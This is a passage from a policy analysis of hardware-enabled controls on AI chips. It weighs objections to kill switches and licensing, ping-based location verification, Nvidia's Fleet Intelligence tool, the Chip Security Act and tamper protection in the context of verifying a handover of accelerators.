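Critics of on-chip controls make four arguments. Attackers or insiders could misuse a built-in off switch. Whoever controls the switch has power over the chips' new owner. Monitoring can turn into surveillance or concentrate power in a few hands. Buyers may also choose chips without the controls, so the controls would cover less of the world's compute.

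### A weakness that attackers could use

Nvidia set out the security argument in August 2025 in *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*. Its processors run in CT scanners, air-traffic radar and self-driving cars as well as in AI data centres, and the company says a way to disable them from outside would be "a gift to hackers and hostile actors". Good security uses several safeguards, so that no single failure compromises the whole system. An attacker who breaks into a kill switch once might stop every chip that has it, and the owner can't remove a flaw wired into the hardware.

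Some of that list does not apply to current proposals, which target data-centre chips and leave out consumer devices. But the worry about flaws is well founded. Baker and colleagues, who favour verification, describe several cases in which lone researchers with small budgets got past the hardware security of leading companies. In 2020, a graduate student with a laptop broke an Intel security module that had a high security certification.

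Nvidia's historical example is the Clipper chip, which the US National Security Agency backed in 1993. The chip would have encrypted people's communications, but the government would have kept access to the keys so that law enforcement could read the messages, an arrangement called key escrow. Researchers found basic flaws in the system, and the government dropped the plan after fierce opposition. Nvidia argues that the plan made everyone's security depend on one central system, and that users lost confidence simply because they knew the government had access.

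Licensing is only partly comparable to key escrow. A thief with the escrowed keys could have read other people's messages, while one with a licensor's signing key could issue licences to chips that shouldn't have them, which would defeat the control but wouldn't stop anyone's work. To stop the custodian's 100,000 chips, an outside attacker would have to keep the licensing service down until their licences ran out, which would take at most three days with three-day licences. The licensing service is therefore a single point of failure of the kind Nvidia describes, even if the chips have no flaws.

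An insider could do more lasting damage. In Petrie's firmware design, a chip accepts only a licence with a higher number than any it has used. Suppose someone at the licensor also had access to the custodian's servers, perhaps through the company's old remote-management account. That person could load a licence with the highest possible number and a tiny allowance. The chip would soon stop and would reject every later licence. Licences tied to one-time numbers don't have this weakness.

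One reply is to build chips that can report data but can't be disabled. Nvidia offers something close to this. In December 2025, it announced an optional service, now called Fleet Intelligence, that collects readings such as power use, temperature and errors from a customer's GPUs. The service is now generally available at no cost. It can check every day that the firmware is genuine, and the program on the customer's servers is open source and can only read data. Nvidia evidently doesn't object to attestation that the owner has chosen, though it strongly objects to kill switches.

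The service would need changes before it could support a handover. It attests only Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips, so H100s would need the separate exchange described earlier. It also sends its readings to Nvidia, and any regular connection to an outside server gives attackers a target. Hoefer (2025), in *Why Tracking The Location Of AI Chips Is a Mirage*, warns that "call home" features would expose chips to spoofing and targeted attacks. Hoefer is a government relations strategist and was writing about location tracking, but the point applies to any remote reporting. The custodian could reduce the risk by collecting the reports inside its own building and sending them out over one monitored connection. An intruder on that connection might steal or block reports, but the connection would carry no command for stopping the chips.

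### Power over the new owner

Nvidia compares a kill switch to a car whose dealer keeps a remote control for the parking brake. In a handover, the former holder's government could hold that remote control. If it could withhold the chips' licences, it would keep a veto over their use and the transfer would be incomplete. Ansari contrasts this with the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear facilities with their governments' consent but cannot switch them off remotely.

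China has already raised this objection about chips sold there. On 31 July 2025, the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, summoned Nvidia to explain alleged backdoors in the H20, a chip designed for the Chinese market. The regulator cited American lawmakers' calls for tracking features in exported chips, and claimed that American AI experts had revealed that Nvidia's chips had mature technology for tracking and remote shutdown (TRT World, 2025). Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors allowing remote access or control, according to CTV News' *China summons Nvidia over backdoor safety risks in H20 chips*.

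Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks* (2025) explains that a summons is not usually a penalty under Chinese law. But the pressure on Nvidia continued in August. Reuters' *Chinese state media says Nvidia H20 chips not safe for China* reported that the *People's Daily* had called on the company to provide "convincing security proofs", and that a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster had said a hardware backdoor could allow remote shutdown.

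These accusations don't establish that the H20 had a backdoor. China also had a commercial motive for making them, because it wants its own firms to replace American suppliers. The dispute began about two weeks after Washington allowed H20 sales to resume. Nvidia's denial couldn't settle the matter either, because a buyer has no practical way to confirm that a finished chip lacks a hidden kill switch. A report signed with Nvidia's keys wouldn't reassure a buyer who suspects Nvidia. A custodian that received American chips would have the same problem.

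Beijing's later complaints have been about export policy in general. In July 2026, when Congress was preparing to add the Chip Security Act and two other bills to its annual defence bill, the Chinese embassy responded that the United States should stop "politicising, weaponising and ideologising" trade and technology (Chow, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*, 2026). In November, the foreign ministry condemned a new American rule on remote access to chips (Xinhua, *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"*, 2026). The commerce ministry threatened countermeasures over the same rule (Global Times, *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors*, 2026). Neither ministry was discussing on-chip controls, but a government that takes this view of export rules is unlikely to accept a licence that Washington could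 refuse.

Supporters of on-chip controls often reply that several parties should share the power. Whether that protects the custodian depends on what the parties have to approve. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring several parties to approve any enforcement action. If five governments all had to agree before anyone stopped the chips, one friendly government could keep them running. Petrie suggests requiring several independent bodies to approve a chip's use, which would give each body a veto over that use. Offline licences work in this second way, because the chips stop unless someone renews their licences.

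Requiring fewer signatures would make it harder to cut off the custodian, but easier for the former holder to find allies willing to license its hidden chips. Ansari rates cryptographic control by several parties as "speculative", the lowest of four grades of readiness.

The custodian could instead issue its own licences while the verifier only watched. Baker and colleagues point out that someone might sabotage the machines that sign the licences, and recommend keeping backups in highly secure places.

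Open designs might ease the suspicion that a chip contains a hidden off-switch. According to Ansari, the flexHEG proposal recommends building its guarantee processor around an open-source root of trust such as OpenTitan or Caliptra. Anyone could then search the design for a back door, but they would still have to establish that the factory built that design and added nothing. Petrie concedes that outsiders could trust embedded off-switches only after a detailed investigation of the design, the manufacturing and the way keys get into the chips. Gloria Z finds the case for secure hardware in AI governance compelling, but thinks its biggest problem is that hardware is difficult to audit. Openness therefore helps most with a small separate processor, and much less with an H100, whose design is proprietary and far more complex.

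### Surveillance and concentrated power

Even a chip that nobody can shut down remotely may reveal too much about how it is used. Ansari cites warnings from several researchers who support governing compute. Heim, Anderljung and Belfield say that intrusive measures could infringe civil liberties and entrench existing inequalities of power. Sastry and colleagues worry that corrupt or oppressive officials could misuse tools such as a registry of chips. *The Open-Weight Paradox* says misuse could include spying on legitimate research, suppressing commercial competitors and denying computing power for political reasons.

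How much these controls threaten privacy depends on what the chips report. Basic attestation reveals little beyond a chip's identity and firmware, but power and utilisation readings can show when a company is training a model. Accounting for every chip-hour requires records of the work itself. Ansari argues that perfect privacy and perfect verification can't coexist.

Confidential computing eases this conflict by letting a verifier run an agreed test without seeing the model or data. Baker and colleagues describe a pilot in which the UK's AI Security Institute used it to run safety evaluations with Anthropic and OpenMined, which develops privacy software. But the former holder or a rival state would have to trust the hardware that protects the model and data, so the problem of auditing chips remains.

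The list of chips is sensitive too, because it can show where a country keeps its AI data centres. Hoefer warns that tracking could broadcast sensitive locations, and Baker and colleagues acknowledge that an adversary could use such declarations to choose military targets. They answer that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were. That precedent is reassuring for a treaty between two states with inspectors, but it is less reassuring when a chipmaker keeps the database on its customers.

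Critics also fear that a reporting system will acquire new powers later. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* describes how chips could report their approximate locations, then suggests that they could be made to run only if they can prove they are near a trusted landmark. Supporters of the Chip Security Act point to a clause, quoted in the Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, stating that the bill doesn't require kill switches or geofencing (restricting where a chip will work). But a legislature can repeal such a clause, and a firmware update could add a licence check to some chips that now only report. A report-only design gives lasting protection only if the custodian can refuse such an update or controls which firmware its chips accept.

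Another way to limit surveillance is to apply the rules only to large amounts of compute. Baker and colleagues have in mind a threshold of thousands of chips running for several months, which would exempt most universities and small companies. But a threshold of 2,000 chips would also exempt the 1,000 in the former holder's warehouse. A threshold of 16, as in MIRI's draft treaty, would cover those chips but also many innocent users. Ansari cites Puri's warning that lowering thresholds to block attacks from very small AI systems would significantly disrupt academic and business work.

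In a handover, the verifier can avoid this choice for attestation by requesting reports only from the 100,000 chips on the transfer list. Licensing is harder to limit to particular chips, because the licence check has to be in a chip before anyone hides it, and the former holder may have bought some chips through a front company. To be sure of covering those, the maker would have to put the check in every chip of that model, including those sold to customers with no part in the handover.

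On-chip controls would still concentrate power even if the chips reported nothing about their users. A few countries dominate advanced chip production, and Ansari notes that importing countries will resist controls that give those producers more leverage. A handover to a single body would also concentrate power by design. If that body alone could license every accelerator, it could cut off users it disliked as easily as it could stop the former holder. Ma and Forzani point out that shutting down a whole chip also disrupts other work that shares the system, so a dispute with one user could interrupt many others.

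### Buyers who choose other chips

The commercial argument is that customers will avoid chips that a foreign government might track or stop. The state-affiliated account that attacked the H20 in August 2025 said "we certainly have the option not to buy it" (Reuters, *Nvidia H20 chips ‘unsafe for China’, says Chinese state media*, 2025). *The Open-Weight Paradox* cites the researcher Lennart Heim, who thinks a remote off-switch could significantly discourage even allies from using such chips.

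*The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, compares chips with built-in controls to the American F-35 fighter jet. Spain, Portugal and Switzerland have withdrawn or reconsidered planned purchases of the jet, partly because of concerns about American control through its software. CSIS also says that foreign firms marketed alternatives to the Clipper chip and that American companies lost business. It expects chipmakers in Europe and Israel to benefit if buyers come to see American chips as tools of American policy.

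Both comparisons have weaknesses. The countries that reconsidered the F-35 were also worried about its rising cost, and CSIS gives no figures for the losses from Clipper. An AI company may have fewer alternatives than a buyer of encryption products. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which campaigns for the Chip Security Act, says China can't yet make enough chips to meet global demand.

Companies already sell hardware with built-in restrictions. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2024) points out that iPhones block unauthorised apps, and *New funding round on hardware enabled mechanisms (HEMs)* adds that Nvidia has limited the cryptocurrency mining performance of some GPUs to keep them available for gaming. Customers kept buying these products, but neither restriction lets a foreign government shut down a data centre.

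For a verifier, the damage from lost sales builds up over time. The earlier calculation for older chips assumed that every new chip would have the controls. If a share s of new compute lacks them, and total compute still doubles each year, the share without them after t years is:

> share without controls = 1 ÷ 2^t + s × (1 − 1 ÷ 2^t)

If buyers get a fifth of their new compute from makers that leave the controls out, the share of compute without controls is 25 per cent after four years, instead of about 6 per cent, and never falls below 20 per cent. A former holder planning to cheat would have good reason to buy from those makers.

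Supporters of on-chip controls reply that they could increase sales. CNAS argues that they would allow narrower export restrictions, which would reduce the risk that other countries remove American firms from their supply chains. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund says that location checks would let the United States sell more chips to countries where smuggling is now a concern. These arguments are more persuasive for attestation or location reports, which customers may reasonably accept in exchange for better chips, than for licensing, which would still leave customers with equipment that a foreign government could disable.

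A common standard would give buyers less reason to switch suppliers. *The Open-Weight Paradox* calls for open attestation standards that work across different makers' chips. If Nvidia and Huawei both had to meet one, buyers couldn't avoid the checks by changing supplier. A country acting alone on exports can't impose such a standard on its rivals, but a handover of compute might be part of an agreement between the main chip-producing states. Those states would have to act fairly soon because, as Ansari notes, China is investing heavily to reduce its dependence on foreign manufacturers.

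### When the custodian asks for the control

In its statement, Nvidia condemns controls that work without the user's "knowledge and consent" but accepts optional phone features such as remote wipe, because the user controls them. By that standard, a licence check is much less objectionable when a custodian asks for it on its own chips than when it is forced on a customer.

| Objection | Does it apply to attestation? | Does it apply to licensing? | If the custodian asked for the control |
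|---|---|---|---|
| Attackers could misuse it | A little, through the reporting connection | Yes, by blocking renewals | Still applies |
| Someone else keeps a veto | Only if firmware contains or later adds a stop | Yes | Disappears if the custodian alone issues licences |
| Surveillance and concentrated power | Yes, depending on what the chips report | Yes, especially if renewal requires reports | Weaker for the custodian, but not for its users |
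| Buyers choose other chips | Little, since many customers want it | Yes | Irrelevant to chips already delivered |

The custodian's consent doesn't make a lock on the chips more reliable, although it lets the custodian decide how much risk to accept. The custodian can also agree to share information about its own operations, but researchers or countries that rent time on the chips may not have agreed to share theirs.

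The custodian can consent to a licence check only on the chips it holds, and the check would be far more valuable on the 1,000 accelerators in the warehouse than on other chips. If Nvidia built it into every chip of that model to make sure those 1,000 had it, the check would also be in chips owned by universities, cloud companies and foreign governments with no connection to the handover. Every objection to licensing would apply in full to those owners.

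## Whether knowing a chip's location helps

A location check asks less of a chip's owner than a licence does, because a chip that fails the check keeps running. American lawmakers became interested in such checks because of smuggling. Tavenner (2026), in *Should We Track AI Chips?*, cites an estimate that smugglers took more than 450,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025. A chip may pass through a server maker, a distributor and a reseller before it reaches its user, and any of those sales can be a chance to divert it. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs US export controls, has no reliable way to know where chips end up after the first sale, as one policy researcher says in AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*

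In a handover, the verifier wants to know whether the 100,000 accelerators are at the custodian's site. Delay-based location verification, the method researchers favour for detecting smuggling, could partly answer this. It is also called ping-based verification, after the short messages (pings) that computers send each other to time the reply.

### How a timed reply limits distance

IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, describes the general method. One version works as follows.

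1. The verifier sets up landmark servers, which are secure computers in known places.

2. A landmark sends the chip a fresh random number and starts a clock.

3. The chip signs the number with its private key, as it does in attestation, and sends back the result.

4. The landmark stops the clock when the reply arrives, then checks the signature.

5. The verifier works out the greatest distance the signal could have covered in that time and draws a circle of that radius around the landmark.

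6. Other landmarks do the same, and the chip must be somewhere inside all the circles.

The calculation in step 5 is short:

> greatest distance = round-trip time × signal speed ÷ 2

Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond. If a chip's reply reaches the landmark 10 milliseconds after the landmark sends its request, the signal has travelled at most 2,000 kilometres there and back, so the chip is at most 1,000 kilometres away.

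A circle of that size could cover several countries, but a second landmark narrows the area. If two landmarks are 1,500 kilometres apart and each gets a reply in 10 milliseconds, their circles overlap in a lens-shaped area 500 kilometres wide and about 1,320 kilometres long. A landmark closer to the chip would help more, since a reply in 1 millisecond puts the chip within 100 kilometres of the landmark.

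A quick reply proves that the chip is near, but a slow one doesn't prove that it is far away, because the owner can delay replies. Delays enlarge the area where the chip could be, which weakens the evidence. The method therefore suits an owner who wants to prove where a chip is, which is how IAPS presents it.

### Why real networks blur the answer

Indirect cable routes, waits in routers and the time taken by signing all make a chip seem farther away than it is. Suppose a chip is 300 kilometres from a landmark, the cable between them is 450 kilometres long, and the routers and signing add 2 milliseconds. The round trip then takes 6.5 milliseconds, so the verifier can only say that the chip is within 650 kilometres of the landmark. IAPS puts the precision of delay-based methods at about 10 to 1,000 kilometres, depending on the landmarks and the calculation.

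A verifier could get a smaller circle by measuring how long replies usually take from known places and using that typical speed instead of the physical limit. But this replaces a firm limit with an estimate, which an adversary can distort. *Secure Client and Server Geolocation Over the Internet* (2019) reports that an attacker who lengthened some delays and shortened others could forge a location to within a few tens of kilometres of a chosen spot. The attacker could shorten delays because ordinary network tools do not protect the timing. Requiring a signed reply to a random number prevents the simplest way of doing this, because nobody can send a valid reply before the number arrives.

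Faster cables can still make a chip seem closer than it is. IAPS warns about dark fibre, which is spare cable that a company or state can use privately, without the queues and detours of the public internet. If the verifier finds that ordinary traffic covers 100 kilometres per millisecond, it will read a 10-millisecond round trip as a distance of 500 kilometres. With a straight private cable, the chip could be 1,000 kilometres away.

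Radio signals travel through air at nearly 300 kilometres per millisecond, so the speed of signals in fibre is not a strict limit. *AI compute governance verifying AI chip location* describes a CNAS proposal that uses the radio speed to set the deadline. If a landmark is 300 kilometres from a border, a chip would have to respond within 2 milliseconds to show that it had not crossed. A chip that had not crossed but used an ordinary fibre connection could meet that deadline only if it was within 200 kilometres of the landmark, even if the cable were perfectly straight and signing took no time. The stricter rule therefore requires the verifier to place landmarks closer to the chips.

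### GPS, internet addresses and the signing key

Satellite positioning seems simpler, but the verifier has to trust the GPS receiver, which works out and reports its own position, and the signals that reach it. GPS is usually accurate to between 3 and 100 metres, according to IAPS. However, its signals often don't reach the inside of a data centre, and IAPS says equipment costing about $200 can fake them.

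An IP address is even weaker evidence. It is a number that identifies an internet connection, and databases match ranges of these numbers to places. An owner can appear to be in another country by routing traffic through a server there. Nearby Wi-Fi networks and phone masts can give a more accurate position, but the chip would typically need an antenna, and IAPS says adversaries have a long record of manipulating these methods too.

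Timed replies are harder to fake because no signal can travel faster than light, but this holds only if the signing key stays in the chip. Someone who copied the key to a small computer in the custodian's hall could use it to answer for a chip in the warehouse. Tee and Happel's *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* proposes recognising each GPU by its physical quirks instead of a key. In small tests, the method re-identified GPUs with up to 100 per cent accuracy.

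### What CSET found

The most thorough public assessment is *Tracking AI Chips*, published in September 2026 by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). It evaluates ways of locating exported chips by four criteria: verifiability, accuracy, security and repeatability. Tavenner's interview with co-author Jacob Feldgoise lists five categories: inspectors' visits, mail inspections, video inspections, inventory software and geolocation. Only visits and ping-based checks met all four criteria, and the others all fell short on security. In a video inspection, for example, an owner could stage a walkthrough or use AI to create a false feed (Avellar, *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, 2026).

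CSET simulated more than 10 million scenarios to compare the costs of inspectors and ping-based checks. In every scenario, ping-based checks found at least as many diverted chips per dollar as inspectors did. CSET concludes that a ping-based system would have a "feasible but non-trivial cost" and recommends using inspectors to follow up the leads the system produces.

Estimates of the landmarks' cost vary. IAPS first estimated that a simple software system would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* (2025) cites a later IAPS estimate of 100 to 500 new servers at about $25,000 a year each, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. A demonstration on H100s used servers rented from Google, so a verifier might not have to build its own. Even $12.5 million a year is small compared with the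 $3 billion price of 100,000 accelerators.

CSET recommends that BIS let companies choose their own methods at first, then require the best ones after a trial period. It also recommends that one body be responsible for knowing where each chip is supposed to be, even after several resales, and that an independent organisation certified by BIS run the landmark servers. It prefers to put the signing function in the chip's firmware. According to R Street Institute's *The Export Control Cascade Part 2* (2026), CSET found that ordinary software would be cheaper but less secure, while new hardware would be the most secure but couldn't help with chips already in use.

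The report acknowledges the method's weaknesses, which CSET thinks have had too little attention. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) relays the report's estimate that the method is accurate to about 20 miles (32 kilometres) at best. At fibre speed, that distance adds only a third of a millisecond to the round trip. A check with that accuracy can't reliably tell two neighbouring data centres apart, or Singapore from Johor Bahru, the Malaysian city just across the strait. It also can't show who is using a chip.

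CSET still thinks location checks would help export enforcement by generating leads and making smuggling more expensive. Proof of a handover has to meet a higher standard. An export agency benefits from catching more smugglers than before, even if many escape, but a rival state deciding whether to give up its own chips wants to know how many the other side still has.

### Nvidia's tool becomes compulsory for some customers

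Nvidia announced Fleet Intelligence, the monitoring service described earlier, as an optional tool in December 2025. If the report behind Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* is right, Nvidia had already begun requiring cloud companies in that region to join a monitoring programme to qualify as official partners.

On 30 November 2026, Nvidia said it would require "neocloud" providers (newer cloud companies that mainly rent out GPUs) outside the United States to use Fleet Intelligence. Nvidia said that customers could use the tool to verify the identity and location of their chips for BIS audits, and that the tool already covered more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs. That is as many as in the running example, but a small part of the millions Nvidia has sold.

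The announcement gave no start date or list of chip models, and Voltgrid News notes that Nvidia hasn't said what will happen to companies that refuse. Some customers may welcome the tool if it helps them get chips. In *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026), a sales executive at a reseller with an Asian hub in Malaysia says his company would adopt the tool if that helped win approval for exports.

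It is less clear how the tool finds a chip. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) reports that the tool estimates a chip's location by combining server readings with communication delays. Nvidia doesn't explain the method in its announcement. In an earlier product description, it says that customers can view their machines in groups enrolled at the same site, but these groupings alone would show only what the customer had declared. For H100s, which the signed checks don't cover, a verifier would have to rely more on software running on the customer's own servers. Nvidia plans to keep visiting customers' sites, which suggests that it doesn't consider the tool sufficient either.

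### The Chip Security Act and the dispute over feasibility

The Chip Security Act would legally require some form of location check. Under the version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026, quoted by Rehman, the Commerce Department would have to require a "chip security mechanism" for every covered chip that is exported or changes hands abroad, within a year of the bill becoming law.

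Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), which summarises reporting by MIT Technology Review, lists three options for that mechanism: inspections, statements from companies, and ping-based signals. Rehman notes that any one would be enough and that the Commerce Department would choose. The text describes inspections as "periodic", and Rehman objects that owners could hide things before a visit they expected. The department could require stronger mechanisms later, but perhaps not until about four years after the bill became law.

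For a verifier, the clause on failures may be the most useful. A company would have to inform BIS whenever a mechanism failed to confirm that a chip had not been diverted, after a reasonable time for repairs, so it would have to explain why a chip had stopped responding.

The chip industry has questioned whether the tracking requirements can work. In July 2025, the Semiconductor Industry Association and other groups called them "burdensome" and asked for a technical review first, according to Transformer. In March 2026 the association, to which Nvidia belongs, described them as "new, untested, and potentially infeasible".

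Representative Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat who cosponsors the bill, gives a different account of Nvidia's private view. As Newsroom America reports, Foster told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's representatives had responded to the technical questions with "yeah, of course we can do this". They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to the magazine's request for comment. Foster wants the bill to pass, so his account alone would be weak evidence. But researchers had already demonstrated the method on H100s, and less than three weeks after the interview Nvidia announced that it would require a location tool for some customers. The claim that estimating a chip's rough location is infeasible is therefore hard to defend. The association's description of the method as "untested" is easier to defend, because a demonstration with a cooperative owner doesn't show how the system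 would perform against a state that wanted to cheat.

The R Street Institute, a Washington think tank, accepts that such a network could be built but objects that it would create new targets for attackers. It argues that a network path into the protected part of the chip would undermine the security that part is meant to provide. This seems too strong, since an H100 already answers attestation challenges that arrive through its host computer, and a timed challenge could take the same route. But the landmark servers would be a new target. R Street cites CSET's range of 39 to 500 servers, and an attacker could flood them with traffic or interfere with the measured delays. In a handover, such an attack could hide the removal of chips by making thousands of compliant chips fail to reply on time at the same moment.

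The Chip Security Act had not become law by 5 December 2026. By mid-October, the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a version of the annual defence bill (Cooper and Burke, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate*, 2026). In November, negotiators were still discussing whether to include the Chip Security Act, and Rehman expected a final text in December. On 3 December, the chair of the Senate Banking Committee, Tim Scott, signalled support for a group of bills to restrict chip sales to China (Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026). Committee members want those measures in the defence bill. Foster plans to propose a bill next year that would require a licence to operate an advanced GPU, which would be much closer to offline licensing.

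The Chip Security Act, even if Congress passes it, will do little to verify a handover by an American company, because it covers exports and transfers abroad. Nvidia's new requirement also leaves out American cloud companies. The 100,000 accelerators in the example could stay in Texas for as long as they are used, and neither rule would apply to them. Neither would cover Huawei's chips, so a Chinese handover would need a separate arrangement.

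### What location adds to a handover

Knowing a chip's location helps most with the custody claim, especially when the chips move a long way. Suppose the American company ships its accelerators to a custodian in Switzerland. A landmark near the custodian's hall sends challenges, and every chip replies within 1 millisecond. Light can travel at most 300 kilometres in that time, out and back, so each chip must be within 150 kilometres of the landmark and none can still be in Texas. China could rent its own server in the area and repeat the test without entering the building, as long as the custodian let the challenges through.

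The deadline also makes it harder for the former holder to relay challenges to a chip it has kept, which attestation alone can't detect. If the chip is 6,000 kilometres away, the relay adds at least 40 milliseconds to the reply, and usually more than 60 by fibre, so the chip would miss the deadline. But if the former holder keeps the chip in a warehouse 10 kilometres from the hall, the relay adds only about a tenth of a millisecond. Even with a landmark inside the hall, the verifier could detect that delay only if it knew almost exactly how long each chip took to sign. Inspectors can check whether the chips are in the hall by looking in the racks.

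Inspectors may also cost less for a handover than in CSET's comparison. CSET considered chips that chains of resellers had spread around the world, while the 12,500 servers in the example stand in a few halls, so a single visit can cover thousands of chips. Timed replies would then mainly serve to check between visits that nobody had moved the chips to another region.

Knowing the chips' location helps much less if they stay in the former holder's building, because the handover doesn't change their address. The replies could show that nobody had taken the chips far away, but not that the former holder had given anything up.

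A site's own security can also interfere with the timing. If the custodian sends all traffic through one monitored connection, and the monitoring adds 5 milliseconds to the round trip, the circle's radius grows by 500 kilometres. A site with no outside connection can't be timed at all. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund points out that the Chip Security Act would allow on-site audits in such cases, and a custodian could do the same.

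None of this affects the control claim. Hoefer gives the example of a GPU in Singapore, which could be running cloud services for an American company or training models for an intermediary with ties to China. Its location would be the same in both cases. The US government in effect accepted this point in November, when it issued separate rules on remote access to chips. In the running example, the company's engineers could use their old remote-management account to direct all 100,000 accelerators from Texas while every chip correctly reported that it was in Switzerland.

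A rival would also have to decide whom to trust with the measurements. A dishonest landmark operator could make a distant chip appear nearby by reporting a shorter time than it measured. CSET's idea of having BIS certify operators suits American export rules, but China would have little reason to accept it. Each side could run its own landmarks, though both would still depend on the chipmaker's certificates to check the signatures.

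IAPS thinks that combining location checks with a chip registry would make large-scale cheating impractical for most non-state groups. But in a handover, the former holder may be a state, with private cables and the means to attack the chips' keys.

### When a missed reply is evidence

The 1,000 accelerators in the warehouse can avoid location checks by staying offline, because training a model requires fast links between them but no internet connection. A landmark that sends them a challenge gets no answer, just as it would if the chips were broken, unplugged or still in their boxes.

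How much the verifier can learn from silence depends on how often honest chips are silent. Suppose that a hidden chip never replies, that a share h of the listed chips are hidden, and that an honest chip fails to reply with probability q. Then:

> chance that a silent chip is hidden = h ÷ (h + (1 − h) × q)

In the example, about 1 per cent of the company's chips are hidden. The values of q below are illustrations, not measurements.

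| Situation | Honest chips that miss a reply | Chance that a silent chip is hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Chips in constant use on a reliable network | 0.1% | 91% |
| Chips in constant use with occasional faults | 1% | 50% |
| Chips that owners often switch off | 10% | 9% |
| Chips in transit or storage, half of them without power | 50% | 2% |

A missed reply is therefore strong evidence when the chip should have been running, had responded regularly before, and belonged to a group that rarely fails. IAPS lists chips that stop reporting among the signs that regulators should investigate. If 1,000 chips in one hall stop responding on the same night while those nearby continue, random breakdowns are a very unlikely explanation. A cut cable or a failed power supply could still be responsible, but an inspector can check for those.

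Silence from a chip reveals almost nothing during the move itself. Avellar notes that delay-based checks give little visibility while chips are being shipped or stored, which is when a former holder could most easily remove some. Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips* describes an older solution, in which employees followed chips from the factory to their destination and accounted for every sealed crate. It calls this expensive and open to abuse, and nobody could do it for every chip sold in the world. But it is realistic for one planned shipment of 12,500 servers, particularly if the custodian and the rival both send people.

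A lack of replies also doesn't show whether the former holder hid a chip or destroyed it. If the company says that it scrapped the missing 1,000 last year, the silence is consistent with that claim, so the verifier needs records or witnesses to check it. The verifier also wouldn't expect replies from chips that can't sign one, such as most older chips, or from chips that nobody listed because the company bought them through another firm.

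The checks would therefore have to begin well before the handover, while the company still had a reason to keep its chips online. A year of regular replies would give the verifier a list of working chips and how long each usually takes to reply. To hold back 1,000 chips, the company would then have to let them stop replying while the verifier was watching, or have kept them off the list from the start. Rehman makes a similar point about the Chip Security Act, which would allow but not require the Commerce Department to record the location and user of every exported advanced chip. Rehman wants the records to be compulsory because they could later help verify a treaty. A handover by an American company would need similar records for chips in the United States.

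## Whether a state could alter chips undetected

Attestation reports, licences and timed replies all depend on secrets and circuits inside the chip, and the calculations so far mostly assume that these are intact. But the former holder, which had sole possession of the chips for years, may be a state or have a state's help.

### Three chances to tamper

The earliest opportunity to alter a chip is during its design and manufacture. A change to the design, or to the factory's copy of it, appears in every chip from the production run, so nobody needs to touch the chips afterwards. This matters most if the former holder is also the chipmaker or has power over it. Gloria Z thinks that relying only on hardware vendors from one country would probably be unacceptable under a treaty. Petrie and Aarne warn that even if the factory is honest, someone could divert part of a batch before a later supplier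 adds the guarantee processor, the secure processor that enforces agreed rules.

The former holder can alter the machines before handing them over, working in private for as long as it likes in its own laboratory. Altering the inside of a chip is slow because the attacker has to treat each chip separately. Altering a server is easier because many of its parts unplug, but the custodian can undo some of these changes by replacing parts. Petrie and Aarne describe a standard plug-in module that handles server management, which an operator can swap without changing the motherboard. On servers with such a module, replacing it would remove the small computer that the company's engineers could have used for remote access, but it wouldn't reveal or repair a change inside the accelerator.

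After the transfer, tampering becomes harder to hide, because the custodian can photograph the boards, seal the servers and install cameras. The suspects also change, and now include employees whom the former holder has bribed and, from a rival state's point of view, the custodian itself.

### Resisting, revealing and responding

*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes four kinds of protection against tampering. Tamper-resistant protection makes an attack too expensive for some attackers but not all. Tamper-evident protection lets an inspector notice an attack quickly and cheaply, but doesn't stop it. Tamper-responding protection detects an attack and responds, for example by deleting the keys. The paper reserves "tamper-proof" for protection that no relevant attacker has the skills and money to defeat.

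One product can combine several kinds of tamper protection. Entrust's *Physical Security*, part of the manual for a line of devices that guard cryptographic keys, describes a small model with its electronics set in epoxy inside a sealed case. The epoxy makes tampering harder and would also show damage, but the case hides the epoxy from inspectors, so they have to look for signs of tampering on the seal.

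A tamper-evident seal is useful only if somebody inspects it. If inspectors cannot reach the 1,000 accelerators that the former holder may have kept, seals on them would not help, but a tamper-responding device could still act without an inspector as long as it has power.

The usual benchmark is FIPS 140-3, a standard for cryptographic devices from the US standards agency NIST. The security testing company atsec (2019) summarises the requirements for each of its four levels.

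| Level | Physical protection |
|---|---|
| 1 | Production-grade components |
| 2 | Signs of tampering, and an opaque covering or enclosure |
| 3 | A strong enclosure or coating, a response when someone opens a cover or door, protection from direct probing, and either protection against extreme temperatures and voltages or tests of their effects |
| 4 | Detection and response over the whole enclosure, protection against extreme temperatures and voltages, and defences against deliberately induced faults |

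In 2025 Petrie and Aarne counted four devices certified at Level 4, sold by IBM and Private Machines. Nobody had publicly broken any of them, although researchers had broken an older IBM model. It is unclear whether they would withstand an attack by a state, because a certificate shows only that a device passed the standard's tests.

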